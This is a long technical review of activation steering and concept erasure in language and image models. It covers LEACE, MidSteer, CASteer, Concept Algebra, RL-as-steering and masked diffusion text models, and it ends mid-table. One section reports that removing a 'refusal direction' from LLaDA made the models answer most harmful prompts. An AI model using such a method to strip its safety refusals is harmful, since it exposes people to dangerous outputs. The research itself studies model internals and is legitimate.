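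A steering strength $\beta$ of 1 gives plain projection. At 2, the edit becomes a reflection, so a patch with a value of 3 along $s$ moves to −3. Gaintseva and colleagues use 2 even for erasure. A reflection preserves the length of the activation, and they found that lower strengths suppressed concepts less.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 4,703 prompts, most of which lead to inappropriate images. Steering reduced the number of bare body parts found by a nudity detector, which also counts feet and armpits, from 646 to 12. A second version, which leaves patches with negative values unchanged, reduced it to 7. The CLIP score on ordinary captions dropped only from 31.3 to 30.7 with the first version and to 31.1 with the second. Erasing seven kinds of inappropriate content at once was harder, and even the better version reduced the share of flagged images only from 48.9%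 to 25.6%.

### Switching one concept for another

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, ICML 2026) connects this kind of steering to LEACE. If the activations are standardised, so that every number has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two numbers are correlated, then $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and the LEACE formula becomes the CASteer formula with a strength of 1. In the two-number example, both methods would give (0, 0.5) if the covariance between the two numbers were 0 instead of 0.5. Real activations are not standardised, so ordinary erasure steering changes them more than it has to, though it still brings their covariance with the concept to zero.

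The reflection has a similar counterpart called LEACE-Switch. It subtracts $2k(x)\,c$ instead of $k(x)\,c$, and is the smallest affine edit that reverses the sign of the concept's covariance. But the reversal works in both directions, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. The theory also assumes that every input is one or the other, so it doesn't cover inputs that are neither, such as cows.

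MidSteer avoids both problems with a different condition. After the edit, the activations must have the same covariance with "horse" as the original activations had with "motorcycle". If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the covariances for the two concepts, the smallest affine edit that achieves this is

$$f(x) = x + k_1(x)\,(c_2 - c_1)$$

where $k_1(x)$ is the LEACE measure of how much "horse" the activation contains. The edit takes out that much horse and puts in the same amount of motorcycle. If $c_2$ is zero, there is nothing to put in and the formula becomes LEACE.

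This is what each edit does to the point (0.8, 0.5), with (0, 1) as the covariance of the second concept:

| Edit | Result | Covariance with the first concept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | (0, 0.5) | Zero |
| Plain reflection | (−0.8, 0.5) | Reversed |
| LEACE | (0.25, 0.5) | Zero |
| LEACE-Switch | (−0.3, 0.5) | Reversed |
| MidSteer | (0.25, 1.05) | That of the second concept |

The theory requires only that the network's covariance $c_1$ not be zero, because the formula cannot measure a concept that has no linear trace at the chosen layer. Everything else comes from data. Gaintseva and colleagues used 1,000 examples for each concept and 50,000 general prompts for $\Sigma$, although about 5,000 prompts were enough on Llama-2-7B. Estimating $\Sigma$ took less than 15 minutes on the image generator SANA and less than 30 on the language model Qwen2.5-14B. This is done once per model,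 and each new concept then takes about a minute. As with Activation Transport, users can fold the edit into the model's weights.

### Horses and motorcycles in Llama-2 and SDXL

The MidSteer experiments applied the same three formulas (plain steering, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer) to language models and image generators. In the language models, the researchers steered the outputs of every self-attention layer and estimated the statistics from the last token of each prompt. In the image generators, they steered every cross-attention layer and estimated the statistics from all patches.

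The test of switching from horse to motorcycle used 80 prompts that asked for a horse, from "Write a poem about a horse" to "a sketch of a horse", with ten outputs for each. GPT-4o-mini rated how relevant each text was to each concept, from 0 to 10. Images were rated by their CLIP scores, multiplied by 100. An ordinary motorcycle picture scores about 52 for "horse", so a score in the low fifties means that no horse is left.

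These are the results for MidSteer. The cow columns come from prompts that asked for cows, which should stay cows.

| Strength | Llama-2: horse | Llama-2: motorcycle | Llama-2: cow | SDXL: horse | SDXL: motorcycle | SDXL: cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 9.8 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 71.0 | 49.1 | 72.7 |
| 1 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 51.2 | 68.7 | 72.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 50.0 | 67.8 | 65.9 |
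| 3 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 9.7 | 49.2 | 67.2 | 51.0 |

The condition behind MidSteer holds exactly at strength 1. On SDXL, that strength was enough to replace horses with motorcycles, but on Llama-2 it did almost nothing. Llama-2 needed a strength of 3 for a nearly complete switch, and at that strength SDXL also turned cows into motorcycles. So the formula worked on both models, but no single strength worked well for both.

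The theory did better at predicting how the methods would differ. On SDXL, all three replaced horses with motorcycles at their default strengths. But when the prompt asked for a motorcycle, plain steering and LEACE-Switch lowered the motorcycle score from 70.7 to about 53, because they turned motorcycles into horses. MidSteer left it at 70.7. In Llama-2 at strength 3, plain steering likewise cut the motorcycle score on motorcycle prompts from 9.7 to 4.4, and LEACE-Switch cut it to 3.4, while with MidSteer it was 9.8. This pattern follows from the algebra and appeared in both text and images, so it is the best evidence in these experiments that mathematics that makes no reference to either can explain something about the output.

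### Toxicity and violence

The paper also tests switches that matter for safety. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the researchers tried to turn toxicity into helpfulness, using prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. In SDXL, they tried to turn violence into peace. The last column is FID, a measure of how far a set of images has moved from the unsteered ones:

| Method and strength | Toxicity (text) | Helpfulness (text) | Violence (images) | Peace (images) | Image change |
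|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.371 | 0.117 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 0 |
| Plain steering, 3 | 0.369 | 0.102 | 42.2 | 74.5 | 93.6 |
| Plain steering, 5 | 0.380 | 0.029 | 20.8 | 96.5 | 122.2 |
| LEACE-Switch, 3 | 0.344 | 0.117 | 76.0 | 33.2 | 88.9 |
| LEACE-Switch, 5 | 0.346 | 0.116 | 28.2 | 54.5 | 121.6 |
| MidSteer, 3 | 0.309 | 0.117 | 12.5 | 90.5 | 101.5 |
| MidSteer, 5 | 0.281 | 0.117 | 6.0 | 94.0 | 134.6 |

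Plain steering barely changed toxicity in the text model, Llama-2. The score went from 0.371 to 0.369 at strength 3 and 0.380 at strength 5. In the image model, SDXL, the same formula cut the violence score from 99.6 to 42.2 at strength 3 and 20.8 at strength 5, although the images also changed more as the strength rose. Testing the formula on only one of these models would therefore have given a misleading picture of how well it works on the other.

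Weak steering does not fully explain the failure on Llama-2. At strength 5, plain steering left the text as toxic as before, while the average relevance score of the model's answers on unrelated topics, such as mathematics and politeness, fell from 8.46 to 3.11. At the same strength, MidSteer reduced toxicity by about a quarter without affecting answers on unrelated topics.

Toxicity and violence are different concepts, and the researchers measured them with different tools, so the size of the gap between the two models means little. An appendix also reports the same SDXL experiment in CLIP scores, where violence starts at 61.1, and the paper does not explain how this relates to the 99.6 in the main results. In CLIP scores, plain steering at strength 5 removed violence about as well as MidSteer (51.9 against 52.8) but added less peace (64.3 against 73.5). The image result for plain steering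 therefore holds on both scales, but MidSteer's lead in removing violence appears only in the main results.

MidSteer is the least disruptive edit in theory, but it is not always the most effective. On the language model Qwen2.5-14B, plain steering gave lower toxicity than MidSteer at four of the five strengths tested. At best, it reduced toxicity from 0.265 to 0.239, but at that strength the helpfulness score also fell from 0.081 to 0.031.

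### Predicting a concept and using it

If the mathematics explained why these methods work, a concept should disappear from the output once its covariance is zero. Gaintseva and colleagues also tested erasing a concept without replacing it, and the proof covers LEACE at strength 1. At that setting, the horse score in Llama-2 went from 8.6 to 8.5 (on the 0 to 10 scale, this time with a Llama model as judge). In SDXL, it fell from 71.0 to 57.1, most of the way to the level of a picture with no horse.

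Raising the strength to 3 removed the horses from Llama-2's text, where the horse score fell to 0.2. But the score for dogs, on prompts about dogs, fell from 8.7 to 4.0, so the edit also damaged the model's ability to stay on other topics. The same strength did less damage to Qwen2.5-14B, whose horse score fell to 3.0 while its dog score stayed at 8.6.

LEACE's effect differs between two image generators even though its guarantee is the same, so the difference is not simply one between text and images. At strength 1, LEACE lowered the chihuahua score from 75.9 to 55.0 in SDXL but only from 76.4 to 73.0 in SANA, where it took a strength of 2 to bring the score down to 49.3.

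One reason for the mismatch is that later layers may not use the information that a linear predictor can find. Belrose and colleagues showed this in BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words. They erased part of speech from one layer at a time and measured how much worse BERT's predictions became. Erasure did the most harm at layer 11 and made little difference before layer 8, even though linear classifiers read part of speech most accurately from those earlier layers.

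Later layers can also use information that survives erasure. Suppose that, after the edit, some combination of an activation's numbers has the values −1, −1 and 2 for three inputs with the concept and 0, 0 and 0 for three inputs without it. Both averages are 0, so the covariance with the concept is zero. But a rule that assigns the concept to values below −0.5 still classifies five of the six inputs correctly. A neural network has many steps that respond to thresholds, so it may be able to recover a concept this way. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point, that a linear score can still rank two groups differently when their averages are equal.

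The guarantee also covers only activations like those used to estimate the statistics. In the MidSteer experiments on text, those activations came from the last token of the prompt, but the edit has to keep the horse out of hundreds of tokens the model writes afterwards. Belrose and colleagues also fit LEACE layer by layer, as in Activation Transport, and warn that fitting every layer on the unedited model may leave some of the concept in place. These details could explain part of Llama-2's weak response at strength 1, though nobody has isolated their effect.

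Even when an erasure succeeds, a later component can undo some of the benefit. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, so that linear classifiers could predict it no better than chance. This reduced the gap between men and women in how often a profession classifier recognised their true profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained that classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose again to 0.158. Linear classifiers still couldn't predict gender better than chance overall, but the retrained profession classifier treated men and women in the same profession differently.

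CASteer shows that a concept can also mostly disappear from the output without the guarantee. Its usual strength of 2 reverses the sign of the covariance instead of removing the covariance, so a linear classifier could identify the prompts that asked for nudity as easily as before. This setting still cut nudity detections from 646 to 12, because the denoiser drew something different when it received the reflected activations.

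LEACE's proof doesn't depend on what a network has learned. In a language model or denoiser with random weights, LEACE still brings the covariance between the network's representations and any label to zero, even though the output is noise with or without the edit. This is why the same method can run on both text and image models. For the method to work, later layers must also respond to the direction it changes, and that depends on how training has arranged concepts inside the network.

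## Why would text and image models both store concepts as directions?

Training scores a language model on its next-token predictions and a denoiser on its predicted velocities. Neither objective explicitly rewards storing concepts as directions, so it isn't obvious that either network would do so. Researchers have offered closely related mathematical explanations for the two kinds of model, and Victor Veitch of the University of Chicago co-authored all three of the main papers. These explanations apply to the end of the network, but most steering is done in the middle.

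### From word probabilities to directions

The last step of a language model compares the final activation with a stored vector for every word. Write $\lambda(x)$ for the activation after the text $x$ and $\gamma(y)$ for the vector of the word $y$. The probability of that word is then

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')\big)}$$

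This formula is the softmax. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out what it implies for a concept such as male/female. If we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio (the log-odds) is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{queen} \mid x)}{P(\text{king} \mid x)} = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

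So the log-odds between any two words depend linearly on the activation, whatever the model has learned. To get one direction for the whole concept of gender, we also need "queen minus king" to point the same way as "woman minus man" and every other female-male pair.

Suppose the vectors are (1, 2) for "king", (3, 2) for "queen", (0, 1) for "man" and (1, 1) for "woman". The differences are (2, 0) and (1, 0), which are parallel. With an activation of (0.5, 1), the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are 1, which means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds to 3, or odds of about 20 to 1, and also makes "woman" more likely relative to "man".

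The same addition may have side effects. If "King" minus "king" is (0.5, 1), adding (1, 0) also makes a capital letter more likely. Adding (1, −0.5) favours "queen" just as much without changing the odds of a capital letter. So the best direction for reading a concept is not always the best one for changing it. Park and colleagues calculate the direction for changing a concept from the direction for reading it, using the inverse covariance matrix of the word vectors. LEACE makes a similar correction with the covariances of the activations.

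Researchers tested 27 concepts on LLaMA-2 7B, including verb forms, countries and their capitals, and pairs of languages. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts, the word-pair differences lined up with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did. The researchers also steered the model after the words "Long live the". The most likely next word was "king" without steering and "Queen" at a strength of 0.1. At 0.4, "king" was no longer among the top five.

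Park and colleagues also report that unrelated concepts lie almost at right angles. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that such angles appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. This weakens the right angles as evidence, but the parallel word pairs and the steering results don't depend on them.

### Why the word pairs would be parallel

Park and colleagues define a concept's direction by these parallel differences and then check that LLaMA-2 has them. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to explain where the parallel differences come from. In their simplified picture of language, a list of yes/no concepts determines each next word. The text so far settles some of these concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that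 the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female.

Suppose the odds of female to male are the same in every text that leaves gender open, and the same for royal and ordinary words. If the model has learned these odds, every such text satisfies

$$\lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \lambda(x)\cdot\big(\gamma(\text{woman}) - \gamma(\text{man})\big)$$

Moving everything to one side shows that the gap between the two differences is at right angles to $\lambda(x)$ for all of these texts. If their activations span the whole space, the gap must be zero, so the two differences are the same vector. If they span only part of it, the two differences have the same component in that part.

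The assumption holds when concepts are statistically independent, which in real language they often aren't. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second argument, about texts that determine a concept's value. After "She is the", the probability of "king" should be close to zero. The softmax can reach zero only if the log-odds become infinite, so gradient descent keeps pushing the word vectors further apart. In a simplified version of this training problem, they prove that all the word-vector differences for one concept converge to the same direction. This direction separates "she" texts from "he" texts by the widest margin. Under some further conditions on the starting values, the activations of the texts also align with it.

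They then trained small models on artificial data with three to seven concepts. They chose the dependencies between concepts at random, so the concepts were generally not independent. Even so, difference vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same direction. The independence argument alone can't explain this. In LLaMA-2, the direction from French to Spanish sentences was also closest to the direction from French to Spanish words, though the match was much looser than in the artificial data.

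These arguments cover concepts that a single word can express. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that "The earth is flat" is untrue although no single word in it is. Even "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, including their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards. Nguyen and Leng instead compare activations for contrasting prompts and assume that the differences scatter randomly around one true direction. The best estimate of that direction is then the sum of the differences after scaling each to the same length, which is close to a difference of means. This is a good reason to average if the direction exists, but Nguyen and Leng assume that it does.

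### From image probabilities to directions

A denoiser has no list of words and no softmax over them at the end. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, start from a different quantity called the score:

$$s(y \mid x) = \nabla_y \log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is an image and $x$ is a prompt. The score has one entry for each number in the image and points towards changes that would make the image more probable for that prompt. A denoiser that predicts noise also predicts the score, up to a factor that depends only on the noise level. In flow matching, the velocity also contains a term for the current image, but that term cancels when we compare two prompts on the same noisy image.

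Take the subject of a picture, $z$, and its style, $w$. Wang and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if we could generate the part of the image that depends on $z$, the part that depends on $w$ and everything else independently, and then combine them in a reversible way:

$$y = g(y_z, y_w, \xi)$$

Independent parts have probabilities that multiply. The density of the whole image is therefore

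$$p(y \mid z, w) = p(y_z \mid z)\; p(y_w \mid w)\; p(\xi)\; J(y)$$

where $J(y)$ corrects for the change of variables and doesn't depend on either concept. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

$$s(y \mid z, w) = s_z(y) + s_w(y) + s_0(y)$$

Changing the subject from a dog to a cat changes only the first term, so the score changes by the same amount for a Baroque painting as for pop art.

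Suppose an image consists of two numbers, each following a bell curve with variance 1. The first has a mean of 1 for dogs and 3 for cats, and the second has a mean of 2 for pop art and 4 for Baroque. The score of each curve is its mean minus the current value. At the point (0, 0), the score is (3, 4) for a Baroque cat and (1, 4) for a Baroque dog, a difference of (2, 0). In pop art, the scores are (3, 2) and (1, 2), and the difference is again (2, 0).

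The proof fails for concepts that interact in the picture. Wang and colleagues give the example of sex and species: male deer have antlers and men don't, so no part of an image shows maleness independently of species. In the two-number image, maleness might raise the first number for deer and the second for humans. They tested this on Stable Diffusion by taking a direction from the prompts "a buck on the grass" and "a doe on the grass" and applying it to a portrait of a nurse, which did not become a portrait of a man. A language model's vectors for "buck" and "doe" don't have to describe antlers, so concepts that interact in pictures may still be separable in words.

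When the condition is plausible, the method works fairly well. Concept Algebra replaces only the component of the score that belongs to the chosen concept. For a concept with two values, this component lies along at most one direction, and a pair of prompts is enough to find it. The researchers tried 49 unusual combinations, such as a nuclear power plant in a Baroque painting, and asked ten people which image best kept both content and style. On average, the raters chose the image from Concept Algebra 47.6% of the time, the one from the ordinary prompt 16.2%, and the one made by adding the style's whole score 16.4%. In the remaining cases, they found all the images bad.

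The score splits into a sum at each noisy image, but the terms may change from one image to the next, so the direction from dog to cat can differ at every denoising step and for every starting noise. Most methods add one fixed steering vector throughout, which goes beyond what was proved. The proof also requires the concepts to stay separable after noise has been added. Concept Algebra edits the denoiser's output, so it is a form of guidance and not an activation intervention.

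(There is another sense in which diffusion models are linear. Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* reports that a linear Gaussian component dominates their scores. That concerns how the score depends on the noisy image, and doesn't imply that concepts have directions.)

### Is it the same reason?

Both arguments depend on the fact that independent influences multiply probabilities and so add in log-probabilities. They also share a definition of a concept, which Park and colleagues adapted from Wang and colleagues. But the sum appears in the output of a diffusion model, while in a language model the softmax connects log-odds directly to the final activation. Jiang and colleagues draw this contrast, noting that the image argument relies heavily on the score while theirs relies on the softmax.

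The image argument can be brought closer to the language argument, but it still gives a weaker reason to expect directions inside the network. The last layer of a diffusion transformer rescales each patch's activation and multiplies it by a matrix to get the velocity. If changing a dog into a cat changes the velocity in the same way for every style, it must also change the part of the activation that this matrix uses in the same way. But the velocity for one patch has far fewer numbers than the activation, so most of the activation could change in any way without affecting the velocity. LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 word vectors for an activation of 4,096 numbers, which leaves far less room for such changes.

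Work on robots also suggests that the form of the output matters. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) extends the text theory to models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Because predicting movements differs from predicting words, the paper looks for a special mathematical form for the output to work out how a change in activation affects the movement.

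The argument for language models doesn't depend on one particular network. If we multiply all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and adjust the activations to compensate, every probability stays the same. Parallel vectors stay parallel, although the lengths of vectors and the angles between them can change. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, describes a more general "all-or-none" theorem. Under certain conditions, either all models with the same output probabilities have a given linear property or none of them do. The theorem would help explain why steering works on many language models, but it doesn't connect them to image generators, which have different outputs. It also makes some versions of the linear representation hypothesis depend on which networks we count as equivalent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore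 calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family".

### The running sum

The architecture provides a more obvious common reason. Transformers for text and images both use residual connections, so each layer adds its result to the activation it received:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

If we add a vector $v$ after layer 10, it is still part of the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between cancels it. The layers in between mostly begin by rescaling the activation and multiplying it by a matrix. For a matrix $W$,

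$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv$$

Apart from the rescaling, every later layer therefore receives the same extra signal $Wv$ whatever the input was. This makes directions a convenient way for layers to pass information. One layer can add a vector for "female", and a much later layer can detect it with a single dot product. The running sum also connects the middle layers to the end of the network, a connection that the arguments from probability don't cover. U-Nets contain residual connections too, though these networks also resize the image grid along the way.

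Residual connections explain how an added vector can reach later layers in both kinds of model, but they do not determine a concept's direction. As with LEACE, how those layers respond to the vector depends on training. Nonlinear steps inside the layers can also make the same vector affect different inputs differently.

### Image models trained without text

A text-to-image generator might store concepts as directions only because its text encoder does. Image models trained without any text are the clearest test of this, because they have no text encoder.

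In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) studied the activations at the bottleneck of the U-Net, the layer where the image grid is smallest, and called them h-space. According to *CASL* (2026), a study of image editing, this layer can be an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers at each position. Kwon and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and added vectors to the bottleneck during generation. The same vector had the same kind of effect on different images, longer vectors had a stronger effect, and adding several vectors changed several attributes at once.

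Kwon and colleagues used image models trained on faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and portraits from art. None of these models was conditioned on text, and Wang and colleagues confirm that this line of work "does not consider text controlled models". Text still helped find the directions, because Kwon and colleagues described each desired edit in words and used CLIP, which had learned from captions, to search for a vector that produced it. But the image models that responded to these directions had never been trained on text. The weakness of this evidence is that the optimiser might find a vector that scores well under CLIP even if training had not arranged the concept along a direction.

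In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues found directions without using CLIP, prompts, labels or image classifiers. They generated random samples with a model trained on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, and saved the bottleneck activations at every denoising step. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Moving the activations along several of these directions changed a face's pose, gender, age or smile. People named these directions only afterwards, by looking at the pictures.

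They also compared the two strongest components with random directions of the same length. The random directions made only minor changes, and longer steps along them quickly spoiled the image. So not every change to the activations produces a meaningful edit. In another experiment, they subtracted the activations of an unsmiling person from those of a smiling one and added the difference to a third person, who then smiled. Steering a language model with a single pair of prompts uses the same arithmetic.

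Haas and colleagues provide the best evidence that image training alone can produce concept directions, but most of it is selected example pictures of one narrow subject, faces. In a collection of face photographs, the mouth is usually in about the same place. The principal components cover the whole grid, so a smile direction can change the area around the mouth and leave the rest alone. Most steering of text-to-image models instead adds one vector to every patch, and in a street scene a smile could be anywhere.

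The bottleneck also contains only part of the image's information. When Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two face images, the images exchanged attributes such as gender but kept their own backgrounds. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) notes that some information bypasses the bottleneck. In a U-Net, it can do so through connections from early layers to late ones.

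The text encoder therefore cannot be the only source of linear structure in image generators. But a face model can't show how much of that structure a particular text-to-image model learns from images and how much it gets from its encoder. The theory behind Concept Algebra doesn't explain the face model result either. Its proof is about the scores of different prompts, and Wang and colleagues leave its connection to the bottleneck as an open problem.

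### Directions in newer image generators

Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, but *Responsible Text-to-Image Diffusion* (ICML 2026) reports that their attention heads, the separate units within an attention step, encode attributes almost linearly, much like the U-Net bottleneck. The method learns a vector for each concept and adds it to the attention heads, or to the bottleneck if the model has one, without changing the original weights. It worked on SDXL, SD3.5, PixArt and FLUX, so linear control of attributes does not require a U-Net. However, all of these models use text encoders, which may be the source of some of the structure.

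*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay et al., 2026) reports a more surprising case. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves a trained image generator by scoring its images and adjusting its weights to raise the score. It can teach a model to write requested words legibly or include all the requested objects. Since these words and objects vary between prompts, one would expect the changes to activations to depend on the prompt.

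Meral and colleagues took public models that others had improved in this way and tried to reproduce the gains by steering the original models. They added vectors to the output of each layer block. They used different vectors for text tokens and image patches, and for early and late denoising steps, but did not vary them by prompt, individual token or starting noise. On SD3.5-M, the vectors contained 0.29 million numbers in total, compared with 18.8 million in the weight change they replaced. The researchers fitted the vectors to make the steered model's velocities match the improved model's, without using the score.

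The table gives the share of the RL gain that the vectors recovered, and the share recovered by simply adding the average difference between the two models' activations:

| Model | What RL rewarded | Average difference | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Human preference (PickScore) | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore, with no penalty for drifting from the original | 70.8% | 95.2% |
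| SD3.5-M | Legible text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| SD3.5-M | Correct objects and composition | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (PickScore) | 64.7% | 90.0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference (HPSv2.1) | 79.0% | 96.3% |

On two video models, the fitted vectors recovered 89.8% and 111.9% of the gain. They also worked on hard image prompts, recovering 97.7% of the gain on composition prompts that the original SD3.5-M had failed with three different starting noises.

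The researchers also ran RL that changed only the steering vectors. The gains were slightly larger than those of the ordinary RL models, by 4.6% for legible text and 3.6% for PickScore. In a comparison by 25 people, the images were about as popular as those from the ordinary RL models. Meral and colleagues cite similar results in language models from Sinii and colleagues, who trained steering vectors with a mathematics reward and matched or nearly matched full RL training.

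### How a constant vector can help with different prompts

Meral and colleagues traced how the same vectors could improve different words in different images. In joint attention, the amount of attention an image patch pays to a token or another patch depends on the dot product of its own query vector and the other's key vector. Suppose a patch with query $q$ gives a share $m$ of its attention to text tokens, and steering adds the same vector $\delta$ to all the text keys. The new share $m'$ satisfies

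$$\frac{m'}{1-m'} = \frac{m}{1-m}\; e^{\,q\cdot\delta/\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. If a patch gives 20% of its attention to the text and the exponential equals 2, the share rises to 33%. For another patch, with a query at right angles to $\delta$, it stays at 20%. The added vector is constant, but its effect depends on what each patch is looking for. (In SD3.5-M, the formula is only approximate because the model rescales activations before attention.)

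This mechanism depends on the architecture. With cross-attention, patches attend only to text tokens, so an equal shift in all the keys cancels out. In line with this, adding a constant to the key input alone recovered none of the RL gain on Wan2.1, a video model with cross-attention.

To test how steering's effect reaches the image in SD3.5-M, the researchers steered the model but gave its image patches the text keys and values from the unsteered model. Only 20.5% of the gain in legible text and 10.5% of the gain in PickScore remained. With the same replacement, the ordinary RL models kept 26.4% of their gain in legible text and 24.5% of their gain in PickScore. Most of the improvement from either steering or RL training therefore reached the image through the text tokens inside the denoiser.

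The study is strong evidence that a diffusion transformer, like a language model, can respond usefully to constant shifts, but weaker evidence that a concept corresponds to a direction. The vectors for legible text don't contain any particular word, and the unsteered network still has to determine which letters the prompt calls for. The average difference was also not a reliable guide to the right direction. For legible text, the researchers removed the part of the fitted vectors that pointed along the average difference, and the rest still produced 96% of the original gain. A direction in which activations clearly differ may therefore contribute little to the change in the output, as in the erasure results on language models.

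Constant steering vectors did less well when the original model lacked the necessary knowledge. For six fictional people, they recovered between 68% and 83% of the improvement in likeness from DreamBooth, a method that teaches a generator to draw a new person or object from a few pictures. A weight change with the same number of parameters recovered more.

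## Does it matter whether a model writes token by token or removes noise?

Most of the comparisons so far change two things at once. Gemma2-2B produces text and generates it token by token, while SDXL produces images and generates them by removing noise. If a method behaves differently on the two, the cause could be the kind of output or the way the model generates it. But some language models remove noise and some image generators are autoregressive, so there are four combinations to compare:

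| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | Gemma2-2B, Llama3-8B | Infinity |
| Diffusion or flow matching | LLaDA, Dream-7B | SDXL, FLUX.1 |

### Blanks and growing pictures

LLaDA and Dream-7B are masked diffusion language models, in which the noise consists of blanks. A four-word answer starts as four blanks, and the model predicts a word for every blank at once, perhaps "The", "film", "was" and "great", with confidences of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3. The sampling program keeps the most confident prediction, "The", and blanks out the rest. The model then predicts the other three words again, and "great" may now become "dull". LLaDA was trained this way from scratch, whereas Dream-7B started from the weights of an autoregressive model (Aigueperse, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2026, *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation*).

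Early autoregressive image generators treated a picture as one long row of pixels and predicted them one at a time, which is very slow at high resolution, according to *SparVAR* (2026). Infinity uses next-scale prediction, a newer method that starts with a tiny version of the picture, predicts all the tokens of a larger version in parallel, and continues up to full size. *Diversity Has Always Been There in Your Visual Autoregressive Models* (2025) puts the total at about ten steps. Each version depends on the smaller ones before it, so the procedure is autoregressive, but it works from coarse to fine like a denoiser.

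### What happens to a change after it is made

In autoregression, a steered token becomes part of the input for all later tokens. Suppose steering raises the chance of a football word from 1% to 3% at each token. If the tokens were independent, the chance of at least one football word in a 50-token text would rise from 39% to 78%. In practice they are not independent, because once "goalkeeper" is in the text, the model is more likely to continue with football even if the steering stops.

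A denoiser revises the whole picture at every step. In the earlier example, a pixel moved from 0.2 to 0.8 in four equal steps with a velocity of 0.6. If steering adds 0.1 to the velocity at every step, the pixel moves an extra 0.025 each time and ends at 0.9. Although these additions are equal, steering at an early step can have a larger effect because the network responds to the changed picture. If early steering creates a faint dog shape, later steps can add fur and eyes to it. Near the end, the picture is almost finished, and the network mostly continues what is already there.

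Masked diffusion shares features with both methods. Its predictions for the blanks can still change, but in the standard procedure, a word the sampler has kept is permanent and influences the words on both sides of it.

### Removing one direction from LLaDA

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, adapted a method from autoregressive models, using refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, as their example. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the model once each, without answers, and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at several layers and token positions. They then chose the most effective of these directions and removed it by projection at every layer, token and denoising step.

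LLaDA-8B-Instruct and LLaDA-1.5 normally refused almost all of the harmful test prompts, but with the refusal direction removed they refused fewer than one in ten. MMaDA-8B-MixCoT refused only about a quarter of them to begin with, and removing the direction roughly halved that. A direction computed from a single pass over the prompt can therefore control a whole denoising process.

The procedure did affect where the researchers could find the direction. Chat prompts have fixed formatting tokens before and after the user's request. In an autoregressive model, the tokens before the request can't contain information about it, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. LLaDA's attention runs both ways, and directions computed from the tokens before the request worked about as well as directions computed from those after it.

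Steering only the first few denoising steps had a strong effect, most of which came from the first step. Steering only the last few had little effect. Diffusion may not fully explain this, because refusals usually begin with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so the opening words could determine whether any language model refuses. Meral and colleagues mention related findings that alignment training mainly changes the style of a language model's answers or their first tokens.

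Shnaidman and colleagues also tested whether the direction transfers between languages and models. Within LLaDA, a direction found with English prompts worked on Chinese ones, and vice versa. LLaDA's direction had no measurable effect in the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. This experiment can't establish their conclusion that the two architectures represent safety differently, because the two models were trained separately and no mapping was fitted between them. Without a mapping, the direction would probably have failed even between two separately trained autoregressive models.

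### Sentiment and the order of words

Aigueperse and colleagues provide a closer comparison with the earlier text experiments, because they used both a difference of means and a version of Activation Transport that matches each neuron's mean and spread. They fitted both on Amazon reviews and had the models continue 300 other reviews. The table shows the average probability that a classifier gave to the intended quality:

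| Model and aim | No steering | Difference of means | Activation Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, negative sentiment | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LLaDA, subjectivity | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Dream-7B, negative sentiment | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

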